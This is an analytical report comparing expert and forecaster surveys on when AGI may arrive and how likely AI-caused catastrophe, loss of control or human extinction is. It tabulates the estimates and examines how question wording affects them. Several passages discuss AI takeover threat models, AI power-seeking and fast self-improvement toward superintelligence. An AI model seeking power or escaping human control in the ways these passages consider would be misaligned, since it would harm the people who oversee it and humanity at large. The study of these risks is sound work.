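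Respondents gave these answers nearly two years before the end of 2026, and AI has progressed since. The median respondent expected AI to solve an open mathematical problem on the level of a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, but AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. The 2042 date predates that result, and the same people might well give an earlier date today.

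In a smaller and much more recent survey, the technology news outlet Cybernews questioned 103 authors of AI and machine learning papers online between October 1 and 9, 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% of them think AGI already exists, 24.3% expect it within two years, 19.4% expect it in three to five years, and 3.9% consider it impossible. In total, 46.6% expect AGI by October 2028 and 66% by October 2031, so the median answer falls between those dates even if everyone else expects it later.

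These percentages are shares of respondents and don't measure how confident each person was. A respondent who answered "within two years" might have been 55% or 99% confident. Cybernews also set a lower bar than LEAP did. It defined AGI as AI that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained for. This definition sets no condition on cost and doesn't require the AI to cover every occupation. Someone could believe that AI has reached this level and still expect LEAP's version to be many years away.

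Playtech also reports that 52.4% of the respondents think AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough, while 19.4% think current methods are enough and 26.2% think they might be. The timing of breakthroughs is hard to predict, which may help explain why researchers looking at the same systems give such different estimates.

### Earlier dates from people closer to the companies

In February 2026, before the Summit on Existential Security, the organizers asked attendees by what year they thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving. The 59 people who agreed to share their answers were leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and related fields. Their median answer was 2033, with the middle half of answers between 2031 and 2036 and the full range from 2027 to 2045. Forty-eight of them also gave a year for a 25% chance, and their median was 2030.

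AGI in that survey meant AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the job roles in the 2025 economy. A role counted once it was feasible to build machines that do it better and more cheaply than people, even if no employer used them. The roles included construction workers, barbers and restaurant staff. Several respondents said that including physical jobs made their estimates later, and one would have given a date one to three years earlier for computer work alone.

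The summit respondents' median is 17 years earlier than LEAP's conditional date and about 24 years earlier than the unconditional estimate. Most of the gap probably comes from who answered, since people who expect AGI soon are more likely to make a career of AI safety. The definitions can't easily explain it, because each is stricter in some ways. LEAP's requires near-top performance in every office occupation and a majority vote of the panel. The summit's includes most manual work and requires machines to be cheaper than people, while LEAP's allows them to cost five times as much. New evidence is also unlikely to explain much of the gap, because the surveys took place within three months of each other.

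Contributors to Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, arrived at the same year. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) reports that the site's nearly 2,000 contributors gave AGI a 25% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. The article appeared in April 2026, so these figures predate the autumn's events. It also gives the date from AI Impacts' 2023 survey as 2040 instead of 2047, so its other numbers may also be unreliable.

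Metaculus has more than one question about AGI. Its best-known one requires a single system that can do all of the following:

- pass a two-hour Turing test, in which expert judges exchange text, images and audio with it and try to tell it from a human
- assemble a complicated model car from written instructions, given suitable robotic hardware
- score at least 75% in every subject, and 90% on average, in a broad test of academic knowledge
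- solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt.

The date could depend on the model car condition, because a system that met the other three would still have to wait for the robotics. But the question is easier than LEAP's in another way, since a system could meet all four conditions and still be unable to replace a good lawyer or engineer.

Company leaders mostly give earlier dates and vaguer definitions. TechBullion reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic said at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 that AGI would probably arrive within a few years, possibly by 2027. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, had predicted AGI by 2025 and then by 2026, and in Davos he said "by year-end". In February, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, said that AI would match people at most professional work within 12 to 18 months, or by August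 2027 at the latest. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more cautious, giving about a 50% chance of AGI by 2030.

Amodei also made a narrower forecast in Davos. According to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026), he thought the industry was six to 12 months away from AI that handles most software engineering from start to finish. This is more useful than a date for AGI because it concerns one kind of work and has a deadline of January 2027, though people could still disagree about what counts as "most" software engineering.

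A predicted date for AGI can mean little without a definition. Nathan Benaich of the investment firm Air Street Capital ended the predictions in his annual *State of AI Report 2026*, published on October 8, with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026) objects in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the report never defines AGI, so nobody can say what would count as success or failure a year later. Nearly a quarter of researchers would already call the prediction correct under Cybernews' definition, while the median expert would be very surprised to see it come true under LEAP's.

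### November 2026

One of the earliest dates comes from the AI Futures Project, a small research group whose members wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 10, 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote that all of the group's forecasters now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027. This milestone is reached when an AI company would do better with only automated researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. The milestone concerns only AI research, so it could arrive well before AI can do every office job.

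The group changed its forecasts mainly because of a METR report from November 5, which estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks to produce the estimate, but that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. Outsiders therefore can't check the estimate.

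Lifland and colleagues' forecast is conditional, like LEAP's, because it assumes that nobody deliberately and substantially slows AI development. Suppose someone sees a 60% chance of reaching the milestone in 2027 without a slowdown, and a 20% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent that. Their overall estimate for 2027 would be 48%.

Zvi Mowshowitz reached a similar conclusion from his own reading of the evidence. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028 unless there is a slowdown. He also thinks many people who suddenly changed their estimates in November were correcting an earlier mistake, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing their internal pace for months.

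The table compares the main estimates.

| Group or person | Date of forecast | Milestone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every non-physical occupation, at up to five times the cost; most panelists agree | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Same | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
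| 1,580 published AI researchers | December 2024 | HLMI: every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | 50% by 2042 |
| Same survey | December 2024 | FAOL: machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply | 50% by 2098 |
| 103 authors of AI papers (Cybernews) | October 2026 | Wide range of intellectual tasks, at the level of a well-trained person | 22.3% say it exists; middle answer in three to five years |
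| 59 AI safety leaders | February 2026 | Could automate more than 90% of job roles, including physical ones | Median 2033 |
| Metaculus contributors | Early 2026 | AGI; criteria vary by question | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 without a major slowdown |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2026 | AGI, no measurable threshold | Within a few years, possibly by 2027 |
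| Elon Musk, xAI | January 2026 | AGI, no measurable threshold | By the end of 2026 |
| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft AI | February 2026 | Human-level performance on most professional tasks | Within 12 to 18 months |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Early 2026 | AGI, no measurable threshold | About 50% by 2030 |

### How the dates have moved

In the earliest of the well-known surveys, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) questioned several groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. The median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance by some point between 2040 and 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. Those dates would look ordinary today. Müller and Bostrom defined the term as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, an easier standard than AI Impacts' "every task".

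AI Impacts has asked nearly the same questions in four surveys:

| Survey | Respondents | HLMI 50% likely by | Years away | FAOL 50% likely by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

Portfolio gives the 2022 estimate for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as 2059, but Grace and colleagues imply that it was 2060, because they describe the 2023 estimate, 2047, as 13 years earlier than the previous one.

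Between 2016 and 2022, researchers' expected date for HLMI moved only one year earlier, while their expected date for FAOL moved 28 years later. The FAOL shift is hard to explain as a change of mind about AI, given that the HLMI date barely changed. Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT, the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier and the FAOL date 48 years earlier.

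The sample also changed in 2023. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) explains that the first two surveys covered authors from only two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, while the later ones covered six venues. This could explain some of the shift, but probably not most of it, because the dates moved earlier again in the 2024 survey, which used the same six venues as the 2023 one.

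The medians also don't show the fairly high chance of early arrival. In 2023, the combined forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027, 20 years before the median date of 2047, and FAOL a 10% chance by 2037.

News reports often exaggerate how far opinion has moved by comparing different groups. A TechBullion headline says predictions fell from 2060 to 2033. The article describes the earlier estimate as the expert median, but 2033 comes from Metaculus, whose contributors need no expertise in AI. Published researchers' estimate moved from 2061 to 2042, a much smaller change than on Metaculus, where the article says the median was about 2070 in 2020. Sarma and colleagues found a similar split in early 2026. Prediction markets and models of computing power had central estimates in the 2030s, much earlier than the latest researcher survey then available.

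In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, LEAP participants answered a related question about how important AI will be by 2040. They used a scale from the statistician Nate Silver, on which level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and level 8 a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of the participants stayed within one level of their first answer, despite nine months of rapid progress in AI.

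The AI Futures Project has changed its forecasts much more, and in both directions. It published *AI 2027* in April 2025 with 2027 as the most likely year for AI to automate coding. Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's leader, has said that the group's own timelines were somewhat longer even then. In February 2026, the group judged that progress had reached about two thirds of the scenario's pace, according to the Observer. By then Kokotajlo had moved his own estimate to "around 2030", and the group's model put superintelligence in 2034, according to The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'*.

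The dates then moved earlier again. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. By August he gave a Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance before 2029, and in November the whole group settled on 2027. These dates aren't a single series because they belong to different milestones, but the swings show how sensitive such forecasts are to a few months of evidence. They also make the November forecast less certain than it sounds, since slower progress in the spring of 2027 could push it back again.

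### From human level to superintelligence

Most of these dates are for AI that matches or moderately exceeds skilled people, and superintelligence would come later. In 2022, AI Impacts asked researchers how likely machines would be to become vastly better than humans at all professions once high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists. The median answers were 10% within two years of HLMI and 60% within 30 years.

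Those answers imply roughly a 30% minimum chance of superintelligence by 2090. The same survey gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2060, and multiplying that by the 60% chance of vastly superhuman machines within the following 30 years gives 30%. The true figure would be higher, because HLMI could also arrive after 2060 and advance quickly. As with LEAP's medians, multiplying the middle answers from two questions gives only an approximation.

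Müller and Bostrom's respondents expected AI to move from human-level to superintelligence in less than 30 years. Researchers in the 2026 Cybernews survey were divided on when AI would be far better than the best human experts in many intellectual fields. Of those who answered, 5.9% said such AI already exists, 20.6% expected it in six to 10 years, and 12.7% thought it could take more than 25 years.

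Many AI safety researchers expect a much faster transition, because AI that can do AI research could improve its successors. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in Mother Jones, wrote in November 2026 that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. HLMI, as AI Impacts defines it, could also do AI research better and more cheaply than people, yet the median researcher in 2022 gave only a 10% chance of vastly superhuman machines within two years of it. Those researchers may have expected limited computing power or slow experiments to hold AI back, or they may not have thought much about the feedback loop when answering a short questionnaire. A one-year transition would leave very little time to correct mistakes after human-level AI arrives, while a 30-year transition would leave much more.

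## How likely do experts think loss of control or extinction is?

In LEAP's ninth wave, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, panelists estimated the probability of a five-year period in which an AI-related catastrophe kills more than 10% of the people who were alive when the period began. The median expert estimate is 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and 1%, 5% and 10% by the same years if it is rapid.

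In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute describes the difference in risk as roughly fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the ratio is more than 12 to 1. Each set of figures assumes its scenario happens, so neither is an overall forecast.

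The threshold of 10% of humanity is more than 800 million people. By comparison, World War II killed about 3% of the world's population over six years. Some panelists doubted that a disaster would reach this size, because they expected smaller ones to prompt governments to take protective measures first. Others stressed that rapid AI progress would leave less time for such measures.

The question is about mass death, not loss of control, so an AI takeover of governments that left nearly everyone alive would not count. A pandemic that terrorists started with an AI's help might count. The institute calls the event both "AI-related" and "directly caused by AI", and such a pandemic fits the first description better. Extinction within five years would certainly count, so a panelist's probability of sudden extinction from AI can't be higher than her answer, but her probability of humans losing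 control could be much higher.

The panel also estimated the risk of a catastrophe of the same size from any cause, including nuclear war and natural pandemics. With rapid AI progress, the median expert puts this risk at 15% by 2100, compared with 10% for AI alone. The institute also calculated AI's share of the total risk for each respondent. The median was about two thirds with rapid progress and roughly 30% with slow progress. Respondents who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming part of every route to catastrophe, so a disaster without it is hard to imagine.

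### Smaller disasters

The probabilities are far higher for less extreme events. The median LEAP expert gives a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster says 70% and the median member of the public 35%. If such an event happens, experts and superforecasters give a 25% chance that it happens by 2031 and a 50% chance that it happens by 2035. Multiplying the experts' medians gives an overall chance of about 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035. The causes they mentioned most often were AI errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks.

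*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on the survey by MIT and University of Queensland researchers. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI in a Delphi study, which has several rounds with feedback between them. For 18 of the risks, they put the chance of a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030 above 10% if companies and governments carry on as usual. With practical safety measures in place, they still put it above 10% for five: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralization of power.

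These numbers are far higher than LEAP's 0.08% to 1% by 2030, but the Delphi study counted a million deaths or a $100 billion loss as catastrophic. LEAP's threshold for mass death is more than 800 million deaths, and a single severe cyberattack might cause a $100 billion loss without killing anyone. The study's figures fit much better with LEAP's forecast for smaller disasters, which uses the same financial threshold.

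### What AI researchers say about extinction

AI Impacts' surveys come closer to loss of control. In 2023, Grace and colleagues gave each respondent one of three questions about extinction:

- The general question asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction". It also covered any "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".
- The control question asked about the same outcomes, but named "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" as the cause.
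- The 100-year question was the general question with the deadline "within the next 100 years".

| Question | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Control | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| 100-year | 655 | 5% | 41% |

Grace and colleagues describe the shares in the last column as "greater than 10%" in one passage and "at least 10%" in others. For the control question, "at least 10%" must be right, because if 51% of respondents had answered more than 10%, the median would also have been more than 10%. The difference matters because many people choose 10%, a round number.

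Only the control question mentions humans being unable to control AI. Answers to the other two could include, for example, a war in which generals use AI weapons as they intended. The control question had a higher median answer than the general question, even though it describes a special case of the same event.

Even the control question covers only loss of control that results in extinction or permanent disempowerment. Someone who expects AI systems to escape control for a year, until people shut them down, should leave that possibility out of their answer. A respondent's probability of any loss of control should therefore be at least as high as their answer, and it may be much higher.

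The mean answer to the general question was 16.2%, more than three times the median, because a minority gave very high answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5% to a slightly altered version of the question, which the audience of an AI risk event at Harvard University answered before it began. These people had chosen to attend, so their answers are weak evidence of what experts believe.

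Nearly all respondents to the 2023 survey answered a separate question about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). They assumed that HLMI would exist at some point and divided 100% probability among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median probability for the extremely bad outcome was 5% and the mean was 9%, and 38% of respondents gave it at least 10%.

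Of these respondents, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. A researcher can expect AI to benefit humanity and still see a serious risk that AI will destroy humanity.

The median for extremely bad outcomes was also 5% in 2016 and 2022, although the mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023. The median was 2% in a 2019 survey of researchers who had published at two of the same conferences.

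The 2023 respondents also estimated how likely at least some leading AI systems were to have each of 11 traits in 2043. Taking actions to gain power was the only trait with a median answer below "even chance", though respondents disagreed about it. Since many arguments that AI will take over depend on it seeking power, this is some evidence that the typical researcher doesn't regard a takeover as the default outcome.

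### A higher median in 2024

In December 2024, the median answer to the general question was 10%, twice the 2023 figure. Portfolio reports that the mean was 18.3%, up from 16.2% a year earlier. Across all three versions of the question, the mean of the 1,489 answers was 18.2%. About 51% of these respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

The doubled median makes the change in opinion look larger than the other figures do. In 2023, 47% of respondents had already answered the general question with 10% or more. If few people chose numbers between 5% and 10%, the median would jump from 5% to 10% once that share reached half. An increase of about three percentage points in the share could therefore have doubled the median, while the mean rose by only about two points.

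A researcher can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about problems they see every day, such as deepfakes. In the 2024 survey, 83% considered the spread of false information a substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also cites a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open-ended question.

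### The autumn 2026 survey

On November 7, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of AI researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. This is almost certainly the survey Cybernews released in late October, not an additional sample. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that nearly 40% of researchers in the Cybernews survey wanted slower development and 15.7% wanted a temporary pause, or about 55% in total.

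More than four in 10 of Cybernews's 103 respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe this century. That is close to the 41% who gave at least 10% on AI Impacts' 100-year question in 2023, so it does not suggest a sudden surge in fear. But "catastrophe" could cover much milder events than extinction or permanent disempowerment. The sample is also so small that, even if Cybernews had picked respondents at random, a share of around 40% would have a margin of error of nearly 10 percentage points either way.

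Cybernews also asked whether an AI system that can improve itself could pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Playtech reports that 30.4% of respondents found this very plausible, 33.3% somewhat plausible, and 7.8% not at all plausible. Someone who gives an event a 5% chance could easily call it plausible, so these answers can't be read as probabilities.

Most respondents did not consider loss of control the main danger. For the next 10 years, 37.9% were most worried about malicious use, such as cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons. Another 28.2% chose structural effects, such as economic disruption and the concentration of power. A smaller share chose AI systems pursuing goals that people did not intend.

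### Superforecasters and specialists

The lowest figures from any large group come from the XPT superforecasters. Their median probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, while the AI experts' median was 3%. Grace and colleagues list the results with 95% confidence intervals:

| XPT group | Median for extinction from AI by 2100 | 95% interval for the median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10% to 0.75% |
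| AI experts | 3% | 0.49% to 10% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1% to 4.03% |
| General existential risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9% to 14% |

Individual answers spanned a far wider range than these intervals. The middle 90% of answers from superforecasters and domain experts ran from less than one in a million to 37%, excluding seven people who answered exactly zero.

XPT's figures cover only extinction, not permanent disempowerment, so the AI experts' 3% could be compatible with the 5% that AI Impacts' respondents gave for the two outcomes together. The forecasts are also old, since the tournament ended in October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

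The Forecasting Research Institute found that the median domain expert gave a 6% chance of extinction by 2100 from all causes combined, while the median superforecaster gave 1%. Their estimates for catastrophes in general were proportionally closer, at 20% and 9%. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war.

### AI safety leaders

The 59 AI safety leaders who gave dates for AGI in February 2026 also estimated the risk, and their estimates were much higher. Their median probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Half of the answers were between 14% and 50%, and all were between 5% and 95%. Nine people gave at least 70%. The respondents already work on these dangers, which helps explain the high figures.

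The question covered extinction or disempowerment from any cause and did not mention AI. One respondent said most of their probability came from the indirect effects of technology, such as a nuclear war after civilization collapses. AI probably accounts for most of the 25% in a group like this, but the survey did not measure how much.

Respondents also disagreed about what disempowerment means, so two people could expect the same future and give very different answers. One gave extinction less than a 10% chance but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad. Another would not call it disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence, even if humans as they exist today were gone.

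People who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was weak, at −0.25. Differences in when they expected AGI account for only about 6% of the variation in their risk estimates (the square of the correlation).

### From takeover to extinction

In an online discussion of the February survey, Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety organization Redwood Research, put the chance of an AI takeover within 10 years at about 35%, one of the few recent estimates for a takeover itself. He mostly agreed with the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt about what would follow. Greenblatt estimates that if AI takes over, on average about half of the people alive at the time would die, and there would be about a 25% chance of human extinction within 300 years.

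Together, these figures give roughly a 9% chance of a takeover within 10 years that eventually leads to extinction:

0.35 × 0.25 ≈ 0.09

Someone who holds these views could honestly report either 35% or 9% as their p(doom), depending on whether they take "doom" to mean losing control or everyone dying. In September 2026, Paul Christiano warned specifically about control, citing a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*), but the warning didn't include a number.

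### Estimates from prominent individuals

According to the economist Tim Harford, Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC in 2026 that a p(doom) of 10% was "not unreasonable", but that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate. Hubinger's lower bound was also 10%, but he was estimating the chance of extinction within a decade, while Hinton did not clearly specify an event or deadline.

Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, gave at least a 10% chance that AI could lead to human extinction, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. His estimate comes from a series of interviews that the nonprofit Palisade Research published in September 2026. In the same series, Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chance of extinction to a coin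 flip. Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts and says they are not representative, SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes.

*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that Irving gave no time horizon. It also cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. His unconditional estimate could be much lower.

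Dario Amodei now avoids single figures, but in September 2025 he gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly" with AI. He set no deadline, and the phrase could describe many outcomes in which humanity survives. Yoshua Bengio, who shared computer science's Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun, told Australia's ABC in July 2023 that he put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at around 20%. Both estimates predate the events of 2026, so they may not reflect the two men's current views.

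Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is close to certain of disaster if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's. He and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that everyone would die. His overall probability of extinction also depends on how likely governments are to stop it from being built, as the book asks them to. At the other extreme, LeCun had by 2024 put the risk below 0.01%, less than the chance of an asteroid wiping out humanity. Different definitions or deadlines cannot explain the gap between that figure and Irving's estimate of about 50%.

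In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord gave what became the standard reference figure, a 10% chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe within the next 100 years. That is 100 times the 0.1% chance he gave for nuclear war. The XPT superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.38% from AI and 0.074% from nuclear war, a ratio of only about 5 to 1. Hubinger's 10% covers only a decade, so it implies much greater danger than Ord's 10% for a century. If the risk were the same every year, 10% per decade would add up to about 65% over a century.

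### Forecasts by AI systems

AI systems also began making such forecasts in 2026. Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI forecasters estimate the chance that AI will cause disasters ranging from the loss of about a billion pounds or 1,000 lives to the death of 10% of the world's population. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research identified superforecasters, is part of the project.

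The AI forecasters put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. They put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 8.5% by 2050. Their estimates for AI are compatible with those of LEAP's experts, whose medians for mass death range from 0.08% to 1% by 2030 and from 1% to 5% by 2050, depending on the pace of progress. Harford sees an advantage in covering a range of disasters, because people can observe the smaller ones and may learn from them about the larger ones.

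Agreement between human and AI forecasters is weak evidence that either is right, because the AI systems learned from what people wrote. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers AI Impacts' general question. Their typical answer was about 10%, compared with a median of 5% for the 1,321 researchers who answered it in 2023. Kauk warns that the models' answers are not independent judgments and probably reflect published expert surveys and developers' training choices.

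The 10% is consistent with the Automatic AI Risks Outlook's figure of less than 5%. Kauk's question included disempowerment without deaths and set no deadline, while the Outlook's figure covers only mass death by 2050.

### The estimates side by side

In the table, "none" under "Condition" means the estimate covers every way the future might go. Group figures are medians unless labeled otherwise.

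| Group or person | Event | Deadline | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI-related deaths of over 10% of humanity within five years | 2030; 2050; 2100 | Slow AI progress by 2030 | 0.08%; 1%; 2% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | Same | 2030; 2050; 2100 | Rapid AI progress by 2030 | 1%; 5%; 10% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | None | 62% |
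| LEAP superforecasters, 2026 | Same | 2050 | None | 70% |
| 272 experts in the Delphi study, 2025 | Catastrophe, such as over 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses | 2030 | Business as usual | Over 10% for each of 18 risks |
| AI researchers, 2023, general question | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | None | None | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023, control question | Same outcomes, because humans cannot control AI | None | None | 10% |
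| AI researchers, 2023, 100-year question | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | 100 years | None | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction | None | HLMI exists | 5% (mean 9%) |
| AI researchers, 2024, general question | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | None | None | 10% (mean 18.3%) |
| 103 authors of AI papers (Cybernews), 2026 | Catastrophe caused by AI | This century | None | Over four in 10 people gave at least 10% |
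| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI | 2100 | None | 0.38% |
| XPT AI experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI | 2100 | None | 3% |
| 59 AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | None | 25% (range 5% to 95%) |
| Automatic AI Risks Outlook, 2026 | AI kills about a billion people | 2030; 2050 | None | Under 0.5%; under 5% |
| 241 language models, 2026 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | None | None | About 10% |
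| Evan Hubinger, 2026 | Extinction from AI | 2036 | None | Over 10% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2026 | p(doom), no exact event | None | None | 10% "not unreasonable" |
| Neel Nanda, 2026 | Extinction from AI | None | None | At least 10% |
| Geoffrey Irving, 2026 | Extinction | None | None | About 50% |
| Marcus Williams, 2026 | Extinction from AI | Three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown | 70% |
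| Buck Shlegeris, 2026 | AI takeover | 10 years | None | About 35% |
| Dario Amodei, 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | None | None | 25% |
| Yoshua Bengio, 2023 | Catastrophic outcome | None | None | About 20% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2025 | Extinction from AI | None | Someone builds superintelligence with methods like today's | Near certainty, no number |
| Yann LeCun, by 2024 | AI wipes out humanity | None | None | Under 0.01% |
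| Toby Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from AI | 100 years | None | 10% |

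## How much does the wording of a question change the answer?

AI Impacts randomly assigns respondents different versions of ESPAI's questions, so it can measure how much the wording changes the answers. Some of these effects are larger than the differences in results between surveys.

Without random assignment, the effect of wording is hard to separate from the effects of everything else that changed. The audience at the Harvard event gave far higher estimates of extinction or similar disempowerment than AI researchers had. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* points to the self-selected audience, but the organizers had also added a parenthetical with the word "unimpeded" to the question, offered ranges such as 40–60% instead of a blank for a number, and asked more than two years later.

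### Tasks or occupations

In AI Impacts' four surveys, the forecast date for a 50% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL, "all occupations") was 56 to 104 years later than the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI, "every task"). Grace and colleagues say the gap would seem to be a framing effect if the two terms refer to the same event, but they do not know what causes it.

One candidate is an instruction that only the HLMI group saw, to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The FAOL group could allow for wars or economic collapse. For this to explain the whole gap, researchers would have to be extraordinarily gloomy. In Adamczewski's rerun of the 2023 data, HLMI reaches 50% in 2047, while FAOL reaches only 20% in 2051. If the missing assumption were the only difference, then

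P(FAOL by 2051) ≥ P(no disruption) × P(HLMI by 2051 | no disruption)

The left side is 20% and the last term is at least 50%, so the chance of no disruption can be at most 40%. Respondents would have to believe, on average, that a major disruption to science before 2051 is at least 60% likely.

The preceding questions also differed. Before the FAOL question, respondents forecast when machines could take over the jobs of truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They also named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated and forecast when that would happen. They therefore had a hard case in mind when they answered, while someone forecasting HLMI may have pictured a typical task.

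But the forecasts for individual occupations were also late. In 2023, the dates for surgeon and AI researcher both fell after the date for HLMI. Together, the answers imply that machines will do every task better than people some years before they can do an AI researcher's job. Naming the last occupation can't explain that, because these questions didn't ask about it.

In a 2024 preprint, Grace and colleagues suggested two further causes, based on their experience of testing the questions. Respondents may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or they may have dated the adoption of AI despite the instruction to consider only feasibility. The jobs that respondents named as the last to go are weak evidence for the first idea. The largest category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77. The second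 idea seems most likely to me, because people usually associate occupations with employers, licenses and customers, but the data can't confirm it. AI Impacts could test the possible causes by giving half of the FAOL group the assumption about science, and by leaving out the earlier questions for a random half.

Researchers in the survey also estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it. Grace and colleagues used these answers to calculate when each area would reach human level if it kept the same pace. The median was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. This only weakly supports the earlier date, since AI could match people in most research areas and still fail at many tasks.

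### Years or probabilities

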